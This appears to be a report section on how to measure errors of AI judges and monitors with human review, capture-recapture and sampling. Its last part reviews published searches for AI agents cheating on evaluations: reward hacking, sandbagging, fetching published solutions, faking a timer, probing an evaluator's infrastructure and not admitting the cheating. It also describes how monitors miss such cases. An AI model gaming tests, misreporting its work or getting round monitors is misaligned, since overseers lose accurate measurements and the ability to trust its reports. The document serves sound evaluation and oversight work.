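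The annotator in the follow-up was not blind to the judge's findings, because the instructions were to review the diagnosis and the symptoms that the judge had quoted. The annotator evidently did not defer much to the judge, given how many verdicts the annotator overturned. Seeing the findings may even have encouraged dismissals, if the annotator knew that most verdicts of this kind had been wrong in the sample. A second reader was needed only when the first was unsure.

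Ronaghi and colleagues also found 29 patients with a negative label whose records contained evidence of the diagnosis. Failed calls to the judge had duplicated some records, and reviewers changed 24 of the 29 labels to positive. The random sample had no false negatives, but this result reflects how well the judge reads records and provides little evidence about errors in the software around it.

### Two readers and a tie-breaker

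Adding a second reader and a tie-breaker reduces the errors that readers make independently of each other. If each reader confirms 90% of harmful flags and 5% of harmless ones, a majority of three confirms 97% of harmful flags and 0.7% of harmless ones. The expected number of confirmed flags among the 540 then falls from 61 to about 43, close to the true 40.

Some errors are shared, though, because everyone finds the same cases ambiguous. The 97% agreement in the Ash audit shows that the psychologists were consistent, but they could still have made the same mistakes. On Afrasyab's enriched set, two physicians agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance). The third physician's kappas with them were only 0.51 to 0.57. A study with only the first two would have made the task look easier than it is.

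Experts are also scarce. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests how well language models judge machine-learning research, covered more items instead of collecting several labels for each. With one label per item, an evaluator can still notice copied rationales but has no second opinion to reveal an ordinary mistake.

If only some flags can get a second reading, the evaluator should not choose them by the first reader's verdict alone. Rereading only confirmed flags can lower the count but not raise it, and rereading only dismissed flags has the opposite effect. A version of this problem in laboratories is called discrepant testing, which *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* lists as a source of bias. Rereading a random sample of both confirmed and dismissed flags avoids the problem if the evaluator scales the changes in each sample up to the whole group.

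### Hiding the judge's verdict

Experts who can see the judge's verdict may follow it even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

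These figures cannot be applied directly to adjudication, because rating a mammogram on a scale is different from deciding whether a conversation is harmful, and because the researchers made up the suggestions. But even a tenth of the effect on the most experienced readers, or about 3.7 percentage points, would add 18 false harms to the 40 real ones in the invented collection.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect on text by asking 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. A majority of annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and with 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the interface presented them. If the suggestions had been an AI judge's flags, showing them to reviewers would have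 roughly doubled the judge's measured precision.

The suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators also agreed with each other more, because they had all seen the same suggestions. High agreement between two reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if both could see the judge's verdict. The annotators were not experts, and the themes were subjective. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less susceptible to the suggestions.

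Showing experts the judge's rationale doesn't reliably keep them from deferring to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce deference to AI and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who diagnosed less accurately with wrong advice than with no help.

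Evaluators still show reviewers the judge's verdict because it saves effort. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of AI assistants that detect anomalies, experts saw the judge's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and said whether they agreed. *RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring would minimise anchoring, but rejects it as too laborious because each answer needed five scores. Effort is a weaker objection to blind adjudication, where the expert makes a single yes-or-no decision.

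In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) call a clinician's answer an *endorsement* if the machine's verdict was on the screen and a *measurement* if it was hidden, and they label every rate they report as one or the other. Under this rule, a harm count from experts who saw the judge's verdict would count endorsements.

The judge's quotes can help an expert find an easily overlooked passage in a long conversation. A two-stage review keeps this benefit by having the expert first record a verdict without help, then see the judge's evidence and possibly revise the verdict. The evaluator reports both counts. In *Tampered ML*, the validator similarly made a blind choice before deciding whether an item was valid.

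### Mixing in unflagged items

Hiding the AI judge's verdict does not help if experts know that every item in the batch was flagged. They may also rate the same item differently depending on how many harmful items they expect or have recently seen.

Experts tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cases to the normal work of a 14-radiologist breast-screening practice. With those cases included, about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory set where cancer was common.

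Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices to identify abnormal blood cells while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the change was smaller among experts. Without feedback, the change was small or absent. In an earlier experiment that they describe, people without feedback began to call ethically ambiguous research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rare.

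Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get feedback, since nobody else knows the right answer, and harm is often a matter of degree. A reviewer who sees many false alarms in a row could therefore become careless or start to confirm borderline cases. None of these experiments tested experts on a batch of flagged AI outputs, so it is hard to predict which would happen.

Mixing unflagged items into the batch, as Grossman and Cormack do with legal documents, solves the first problem but makes harm rarer in the batch. In the invented collection, adding 1,000 unflagged outputs to the 540 flagged ones cuts the harmful share by about two thirds. If this makes the experts miss more of the real harms, the confirmed count will be too low. Adding known harmful outputs would raise the share again and measure how many of them the experts recognise as harmful. The breast-screening study suggests that experts may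 not notice the insertions, since no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case.

Reviewing the unflagged outputs also tests how often the experts wrongly confirm harm, because nearly all of these outputs are harmless. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 5% of harmless outputs would report about 50 harms among the 1,000, and one who confirms 87.8% of everything would report 878. But a reviewer who confirms none of them could still wrongly confirm some of the 500 false alarms, which presumably look more like real harm. The evaluator needs a second opinion on the flagged outputs to measure that error rate.

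## Judges that stay silent: a transaction agent and a safety-training judge

In two 2026 studies, the main problem was failures that went unflagged. In one, the final check on an ordering agent flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In the other, a safety judge confidently passed ten harmful responses, and two much stronger models passed nine of them too.

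### An ordering agent with two automatic checks

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The conversations, called rounds, came from a test program, not from real customers.

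An AI judge scores each round as pass or fail on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge can also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate check, the operational gate, then gives the final verdict without using the judge's scores. It fails a round only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a hard-coded rule. The paper's "judge recall" usually means the recall of this gate.

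An analyst read the rounds in full, including the agent's tool calls, to find defects independently. The analyst recorded a *pattern* only when a fault recurred across rounds, scenarios or languages.

| Rounds | Confirmed by human review | Caught automatically | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 | 22% (6% to 55%) |
| 166–265 | 23 defects | 0 | 0% (0% to 14%) |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that pattern recall across all batches was about 18%, close to the one in five in the paper's title, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

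The first batch of 31 rounds is part of the second batch of 100. The gate failed none of the 100, so it presumably did not catch the two patterns in the first 31, although the paper credits it with catching them. They more likely came from a ledger that records every failing score the judge gave. The 23 defects are also in this ledger, so the judge may have detected some of them. The 0% therefore describes the gate, not the language model behind the scores, and it rests on one analyst's reading.

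### What the judge wrote down

In a set of 220 rounds, the gate again failed none, but the judge wrote bug notes on 125. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no category for these problems and scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

An evaluator who treated every note as a flag would have had 125 rounds to check instead of none, but many of the notes were probably false alarms. In a separate blind test, two annotators read 80 rounds, and at least one found a defect in 16 (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of its rounds. If the two sets are comparable and the annotators missed little, at most about a third of the notes were right. Nobody checked the notes round by round, so the claim that the judge often detected the defects is plausible but untested.

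Some defects are also hard to see in a single reply. In one scenario, the customer asks for the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine and then tells the agent to confirm "my order". A judge has to compare several turns to notice that the agent has lost track of the order. Zhang and colleagues found that the more of the conversation a defect involved, the less likely the judge was to catch it.

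### When there are no flags to check

When a judge raises no flags, experts have nothing to review, so the confirmed count is zero. The upper bound on the defect rate then comes only from a random sample of the unflagged pool. If nobody has read such a sample, the data are consistent with any defect rate up to 100%.

The paper's upper limit of 3.7%, based on zero flags in 100 rounds, applies to how often the gate fails a round, not how often the agent makes a mistake. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the defect rate only if people have read the rounds and found no defects.

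The Rogan-Gladen correction can't rescue the estimate either. At a flag rate of zero, it gives the following results.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | −5.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 0/0, undefined |

The judge in the last row never flags anything. As Edwards and colleagues explain, the formula fails when a test is equally likely to be positive for true cases and for everyone else. The first two rows are more dangerous because their results look good. With a specificity of 100%, the estimate and its usual standard error are both zero, so the evaluator would report a defect rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. Replacing negative values with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does, would make the third row look equally good.

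A lack of flags gives an upper bound on the defect rate only if the sensitivity is known, as in HIV screening that verifies only positive tests. For 100 rounds without a flag, the defect rate would be at most about 6% if the sensitivity were 50%, and at most about 13% if it were 22%. Below a sensitivity of about 3%, the lack of flags sets no limit, and the gate's measured sensitivity is compatible with zero.

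Epidemiologists face the same problem when trying to show that a disease has disappeared. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that researchers usually assume perfect specificity here because someone investigates every positive result. The conclusion then depends on sensitivity. In the protocol for an English COVID-19 survey, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, 476 tests without a positive would exclude a prevalence above 1.2% in an area, assuming the test catches 65% of infections. If it caught half as many, the 1.2% limit would double.

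A long silence can be misleading. By July 2016, Nigeria had gone 23 months without detecting wild poliovirus. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) calculated in retrospect that this implied an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus. That month, the virus reappeared in four patients and four healthy contacts. This is consistent with the model, which left a 15% chance that the virus was still circulating. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so surveillance based on paralysed children misses nearly all infections.

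Nightingale's team estimated sensitivity by working through each step between an infection and a positive laboratory result. An evaluator can test an AI judge's pipeline similarly, by following a known defect through it. Planting one order that the agent placed without confirmation would probably have revealed that the gate did not use the judge's scores.

### Recall by pattern is not recall by turn

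Zhang and colleagues also consider a gate that flags 10% of items. If its sensitivity were 18% to 22% and its specificity 95% to 100%, the corrected defect rate would be 29% to 56%. They warn against using these figures as estimates. Nobody measured the specificity, and the sensitivity is for patterns. If the flag rate counts turns, the correction needs the sensitivity for individual turns.

Recall counted by pattern can differ greatly from recall counted by turn. Suppose there are nine patterns, each affecting ten turns, and the judge catches one turn from each of two patterns. Its pattern recall is 2 in 9 (22%), but its turn recall is 2 in 90 (2%). Now suppose those two patterns affect 100 turns each, the other seven affect five each, and the judge catches every turn of the first two. Pattern recall is still 22%, but turn recall is 200 in 235 (85%). If the judge correctly flagged 1% of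 all turns and raised no false flags, the true defect rate would be 45% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. Dividing that 1% by pattern recall would give 4.5% in both.

The test program also favoured long, complicated scenarios, where the gate does worst. Zhang and colleagues expect it to catch a larger share of faults in real traffic, where a higher proportion of them are simple.

### A judge that reports how sure it is

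Some judges return a probability instead of a verdict, so an evaluator can send experts uncertain cases as well as flagged ones. One such judge is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev entered early access in September 2026, and its architecture and training data are not public.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used Jev to train two small language models to respond more safely. In the main version of the training, a response to a harmful prompt earned a higher reward the less likely Jev considered it to be harmful. Jev's probability of harm also divided the responses into three groups:

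- below 7%: Jev passes the response with confidence
- from 7% to 93%: the uncertain band, which can go to a stronger judge
- 93% or above: Jev flags the response with confidence

Experts who read only the flags and the uncertain band would miss 30 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, a set of responses with human labels, because Jev confidently passed them. The next table shows how this number falls as the uncertain band grows.

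| Share of responses in the uncertain band | Harmful responses passed with confidence |
|---|---|
| 19% | 30 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 63% | about 5 |

Half of the misses were therefore fairly close to the original threshold, and experts would find one for about every 11 extra responses they read. They would have to read about 53 to find each of the next ten, and they would not find the last five even if they read most of the collection.

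Other tests of Jev also suggest that reading the uncertain cases first is worthwhile. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), verdicts with at least 90% confidence made up only 21% of Jev's errors on one benchmark and 12% on another. For GPT-6, the figures were 41% and 25%. But confidence is a poor guide when the judge's input is misleading. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), Jev's confidence separated right from wrong answers well when the errors came from Jev itself, but hardly better than chance when an outdated summary caused them.

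### Ten confident misses

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from near the end of two Llama-3.1-8B training runs. Lee, Moon and colleagues used a second safety model, Qwen3Guard, to pick out responses that the judge had confidently passed but that were more likely to be harmful.

| Group | Responses labelled | Harmful by the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both pass | 98 | 2 |
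| Jev passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 8 |
| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 9 |
| Jev flags | 2 | not reported |

The first two rows contain the ten confident misses. The reference judge gpt-oss-120b caught one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only the same one, and GPT-4o-mini, which served as the stronger judge during training, caught none. Qwen3Guard had labelled two of the ten unsafe and another six controversial, but these counts are weak evidence of its sensitivity because its labels determined which responses entered the second row.

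The same models did much better in the uncertain band. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses there and wrongly flagged 8 of the 31 harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini caught 7 and wrongly flagged 18.

These counts are small but enough to show a difference. If GPT-5.6 Sol caught harm at the same rate in both places, a gap at least this large in favour of the uncertain band would occur about once in 1,000 times. The size of the gap is much less certain. The 95% interval is 0.3% to 45% for the rate of one in ten, and 52% to 99.7% for the rate of eight in nine.

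The difference matters when an evaluator uses a stronger judge to search the unflagged pool. In the invented collection, the first judge missed ten harms. A second judge that catches eight in nine such harms would almost certainly find at least one of them, but a judge that catches only one in ten would miss all of them 35% of the time, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the pool contained no harms.

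### How rare are confident misses?

Among the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed, Lee, Moon and colleagues estimate that 0.1% were harmful. The raw share in the sample was 2 in 98, or 2%, but the sample contained 83 substantive answers and only 15 refusals. In the training data, 94.5% of such responses were refusals. Reweighting gives

94.5% × 0/15 + 5.5% × 2/83 = 0.13%.

The 95% upper bound is about 0.4% if refusals are always harmless, but the estimate would have been 6.4% if even one of the 15 refusals had been harmful. True refusals seldom do harm, but in runs that used a different judge for the reward, many responses began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Reading a few hundred more refusals would take little time and would make the estimate depend much less on any one response.

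The 0.1% also does not cover every response that Jev confidently passed. Among those that Qwen3Guard flagged, 13.3% were harmful.

### Were the ten responses really harmful?

The two annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.21), and none of the ten confident misses got a harmful label from both. In most disputes, one designated annotator decided the label. Under this rule, 8 of the 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged counted as harmful. The number would be 20 if one annotator's vote were enough and zero if both had to agree.

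GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 may therefore have been right about some of the responses they supposedly missed. We cannot tell from the audit how far the models share a blind spot and how far the labels are doubtful. The audit also covers only one small model, trained against one judge.

### Other evidence that judges share their misses

The WildGuardTest results suggest that shared misses are not just an artefact of these annotators. When Lee, Moon and colleagues gave each safety model an uncertain band of the same size, Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 10.9% of all harmful responses. If its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of the 30 responses that Jev missed. It missed 15 of them, and another safety model, WildGuard, missed 16.

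Frontier models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 general pairs, each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71%, and a majority vote was right 68% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer.

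Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined errors that Jev made with confidence. When other language models judged the same items, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, against about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Many of those items were ratings on a scale, where human labels are noisy, so some of the apparent errors may again be matters of opinion.

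A stronger judge can still help, especially if it can solve the task itself. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested judges on maths problems with known answers. On hard problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a small model's wrong answers, while two stronger models accepted 5% to 9%. One of the stronger models, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must also have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. Experts could remove these false alarms, but they would have more flagged answers to read.

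The best second judge may be a weaker model of a different kind. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight models on the general pairs, compared with 0.42 between frontier models from different providers. The smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms, but their misses would overlap less with the first judge's. The smaller overlap also matters for any estimate that assumes two judges miss harms independently.

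### Training can move harm to where the judge doesn't see it

Training a model against a judge can lower the judge's sensitivity even if the judge stays the same. Lee, Moon and colleagues compared the first 50 training steps with the second half of training in the two main Llama runs. Harmful responses became rarer, but the share of them that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18% in one run and from 13% to 32% in the other. Training had removed a larger share of the harm that Jev detected than of the harm it missed.

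An evaluator who measured Jev's sensitivity early in the second run and used that figure at the end would therefore underestimate the total harm. If confident passes were the only misses, the estimate would be about 22% too low.

The form of the reward mattered. When each response to a harmful prompt earned either full reward or none, the share of these responses that were harmful but confidently passed by Jev rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other.

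These figures treat Qwen3Guard's labels as the truth, but the human audit upheld only 13.3% of its flags among Jev's confident passes. The percentages could therefore be far off, although the changes measured with gpt-oss-120b were in the same direction. Measuring the sensitivity properly after training would require new human labels on the trained model's responses, including those the judge confidently passed.

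## Cheating in AI agent tests: what a second search found

Evaluators also use AI judges to look for cheating by AI agents. In an agent test, a model gets tools, such as a command line, and a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program usually scores the result. The record of what the model did, called a log, transcript or trace, can run to dozens of pages. Nobody can read thousands of these, so a judge searches them for signs of cheating and people check what it finds. Several organisations have published counts of the cheating found this way, and one compared two searches of the same runs.

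### CAISI's search of its old logs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched logs from its past evaluations for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the summary, say a model cheats when it invalidates a measurement by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the test works. The model may find the answer somewhere it shouldn't have access to, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

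| Benchmark | How models cheated successfully | Cases | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 4 (GPT-5 three, o3 one) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Read a newer version of the code | 2 (o3) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 5 (o4-mini) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Several, by five models | 4.8% |

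The SWE-bench shares come from five models that each attempted 498 tasks, for a total of 2,490 logs. The four Cybench cases are 0.3% of the Cybench logs after rounding, so there were between about 1,100 and 1,600 logs.

People validated every successful case. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers, which might flag every internet search or every solution that differs from the intended one. People can then remove the false alarms, but they would never see a case that no reviewer had flagged. CAISI also gave its AI reviewers the intended solutions and combined the scores of several models.

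### Why the confirmed cases are a floor

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cheating, and Hamin and Edelman call the percentages lower bounds. The four Cybench cases, like any count of confirmed flags, set a minimum but no upper limit.

According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the AI reviewers scored each log against a list of known cheating risks for that benchmark. They could easily have missed a method that wasn't on the list. The difference between 4.8% on CVE-Bench and 0.3% on Cybench may therefore partly reflect how easy each kind of cheating is to spot, since an agent that floods a server with random data leaves an obvious trace.

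Reading a random sample of the unflagged logs would have put an upper limit on the number of missed cases. Suppose there were 1,300 Cybench logs and people read 300 of the unflagged ones without finding any cheating. At 95% confidence, the unflagged logs would contain at most about 13 cases. With the 4 already found, the total would be between 4 and 17, or 0.3% to 1.3% of the logs. Such a sample would have been useful even though CAISI says that spot checks may not catch behaviour this infrequent, because finding no cases still sets a limit.

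The minimum rate is lower for future runs of the same models on the same tasks, because four cases in 1,300 are compatible with a rate as low as 0.1%.

### Sixteen cases on the same benchmark

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool called Meerkat. Meerkat groups similar transcripts, then gives the groups to an AI agent with a plain-language description of the violation to look for. The agent decides which transcripts to read closely and compares them with each other.

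Comparing transcripts can reveal harm that no single transcript shows. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in separate conversations for a script that encrypts files and for a web page that demands payment. Each request looks fairly ordinary, but the script and the page together make ransomware. An expert who reads conversations one at a time could dismiss both, whether the conversations were flagged or randomly sampled.

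Stein and colleagues searched 464 successful Cybench runs from a public collection and found 16 in which the agent had cheated, usually by fetching a published solution. They describe cheating as about four times as prevalent as earlier work had estimated. The earlier count, by CAISI, was four.

| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Its own tests, roughly 1,100 to 1,600 logs | 464 successful runs from a public collection |
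| Successful cheating | 4 cases | 16 cases |
| Models that cheated | 2 | 4 |
| Share | 0.3% of all logs | 3.4% of successful runs |
| Human check | Every reported case | Every reported case |

The definitions match well, since both counts cover agents that solved a puzzle by looking up its answer or a walkthrough, and both exclude failed attempts. The paper's appendix also compares CAISI's four cases with 36 lookups of its own, but that comparison is unfair because the 36 include 11 failed attempts to cheat, where the agent solved the puzzle legitimately, and another 9 cases where people found that the agent had done nothing wrong.

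The two groups searched different transcripts, however, so finding four times as many cases does not mean that cheating was four times as common. Dividing 3.4% by 0.3% gives a factor of eleven, but this compares a share of successful runs with a share of all logs. If CAISI's models had solved 30% of their 1,300 attempts, the four cases would be 1% of successes, and the factor would be about three. If they had solved 60%, it would be nearly seven.

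The comparison also doesn't show that Meerkat is a better detector. Two of its published examples involve GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which are newer than any model in CAISI's search, and CAISI found this kind of cheating only in the more recent and capable models it searched. Fetching a published solution is also visible in a single transcript, so grouping transcripts may have contributed little here. To compare the tools, someone would have to run both on the same transcripts.

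### Nine confirmed runs or 110 suspicious ones

On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Stein and colleagues found that a developer had cheated. The software that ran the model for the top-ranked submission gave it an instruction file that apparently contained the correct answers to two tasks. All four successful runs of one task copied the answer from the file, and all five successful runs of the other wrote down the correct result without doing the required analysis.

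If we treat these nine confirmed runs as failures, the submission's score falls from 81.8% to about 79.8%. But 110 of its 364 successful runs mention the file or "project guidelines". When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of those 110 runs with the same model's results from another submission, the score fell to 71.7% and the submission dropped from first place to fourteenth.

The true effect could be close to either figure. Much of the file's visible advice was ordinary, such as how to install software, and the transcripts don't always show what the file contained. Experts who read every suspicious run would still have to leave many undecided. The result should therefore be a range, with the undecided runs counted as legitimate at one end and as cheating at the other.

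What the search found also depended on which model Meerkat used. It found both patterns of cheating with Claude Opus 4.6, one with GPT-5.4, and neither with GPT-5.4-mini. Opus may also have missed patterns, because any that all three models missed would not appear in this comparison.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, counts attempted cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the analysis covered five models, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%.

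That rate can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successful attempts. Attempts were also far more common than successes in CAISI's logs. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses succeeded.

UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some attempts, but this holds only if the monitor also raised few false alarms. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them, which helps but is weaker than having people confirm every flag. If the monitor still wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, a flag rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 10% if it caught every attempt, or 12% if it caught 80% of them, both below the supposed lower bound.

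UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for the capability results it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated them. It also estimated the monitor's false-negative rate from examples that people had found by hand. This is better than assuming the monitor misses nothing, but the estimate covers only the kinds of cheating that people had already recognised.

Asking the models whether they cheated is no substitute for a search, because they did not consistently admit it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

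One attempt came to light through a security alert. A configuration error had made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Such an alert responds to network activity, so it can catch an attempt even if a judge misunderstands the transcript.

### The runs that METR presumed benign

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, built MALT to find out how well its own monitors worked. MALT is a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. It covers behaviour that can spoil a test, mainly *reward hacking* (cheating for a higher score) and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly).

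| Group | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reviewed by people, problem behaviour found | 1,676 |
| Reviewed by people, benign | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not thoroughly checked | 8,229 |

Based on the runs that people reviewed, METR estimates a false omission rate of 6%, meaning that 6% of the "presumed benign" labels are wrong. That would be about 490 runs. METR had instructed models to misbehave in 1,505 of the 1,676 problem runs, so only about 171 arose naturally. None of the presumed benign runs had such instructions. If METR's estimate is right, its searches found only about a quarter of the natural cases, 171 out of roughly 660.

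Many of the 490 are probably not serious, because MALT's labels also cover milder behaviour, such as giving up early or solving a puzzle by brute force. METR warns that the frequency of its labels does not show how common the behaviour is, because it did not choose runs for review at random. The same problem may affect its 6% figure.

METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs. When it allowed them to flag 5% of benign runs, the best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. These figures may overstate how much the monitors would catch in real use. METR had found the reward-hacking cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and AI classification, so the set leaves out cases that all three missed. Most of the sandbagging resulted from explicit instructions and was often obvious.

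The monitors also missed some blatant cases. In one, an agent was told to make a program run faster but instead altered the clock, so that the program appeared to take a thousandth of the time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Because the score was 0, sending experts the cases with middling scores would not have caught this one.

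### When people can no longer judge the flags

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that METR may one day lose confidence in its own review of flagged runs. Reviewers can easily recognise reward hacking when the model describes what it is doing. Otherwise, they have to know the task well and read the code closely to tell a clever solution from a cheat.

If cheating becomes harder for reviewers to recognise, the confirmed count can fall even though the amount of cheating stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 42 runs that contain real cheating. Reviewers who recognise 95% of these cases will confirm about 40, and reviewers who recognise half will confirm 21. A developer who compared the two audits might wrongly conclude that a new model cheats about half as often.

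Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are clear. On one programming task, agents often assumed the answers were stored somewhere and tried to read them, but no stored answers existed. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it might not really be cheating. Another team could reasonably leave these runs out and report a lower rate from the same transcripts.

METR also searched hidden reasoning with OpenAI's help. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries to its o3 model and returned the 15 with the highest scores, along with 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged ones contained reasoning about reward hacking. Even if all ten random ones were clean, up to 26% of the remaining queries, or about 700, could contain such reasoning, because the sample is so small.

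### Estimating what two searches both missed

METR compared two ways of finding reward hacking in one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: an AI monitor and a check for suspiciously high scores. Both found the same two real cases. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. METR concluded that its totals might be significant underestimates.

*Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating a total from this kind of overlap. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them and see what share of a later catch is marked. In an audit, suppose that search A finds 40 confirmed cases and search B finds 35, with 30 cases found by both.

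| | B finds | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A finds | 30 | 10 |
| A misses | 5 | unknown |

A found 30 of B's 35 cases, which suggests that A's sensitivity is 30/35, or 86%. Dividing A's 40 cases by this figure gives

total = 40 × 35 / 30 = 46.7.

Together, the two searches found 45 different cases, which would leave fewer than two that neither found. The calculation is the same as in HIV screening that verifies only positive tests, except that each search's sensitivity is estimated from the other search instead of an earlier study.

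For METR's runs, the monitor found four cases and the score check found three, with two in common. This gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2, or six cases, including one that both methods missed. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. The monitor caught two of the score check's three cases, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 9% to 99%. If the true share were 9%, the monitor's four cases would imply a total of more than 40.

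Both searches must cover the same items, so the method cannot combine CAISI's four cases with the 16 from Stein and colleagues. Experts also have to check the flags. If they wrongly confirmed five innocent items from each search, with none in common, the estimate in the example would rise from 46.7 to 60 (45 × 40 / 30).

### When both searches overlook the same cases

The formula assumes the searches are independent, which means B is as likely to find a case that A missed as one that A found. This is true if at least one of the searches has the same chance of finding every case. METR's score check, for instance, will usually miss an agent that tried to cheat and failed, because a failed attempt doesn't produce a high score. The estimate would still be right on average if the monitor caught failed and successful attempts equally often.

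More often, some cases are hard for both searches. The invented collection of 100,000 outputs contains 50 harms, and the judge caught 40 of them. If that judge is search A in the table, search B found 30 of the 40 harms that A caught (75%) but only 5 of the 10 that A missed (50%). That leaves five harms that neither search found, three times the estimate.

A complete blind spot is worse because it doesn't change the counts. Suppose the collection also contained 100 harms written in a code that neither search could read. A would still find 40 harms and B would still find 35, with 30 found by both, so the estimate would remain 46.7 although the true total would be 150. A standard formula puts the standard error of the estimate at about 1.5 cases, but this covers only chance variation, not harms that neither search can detect.

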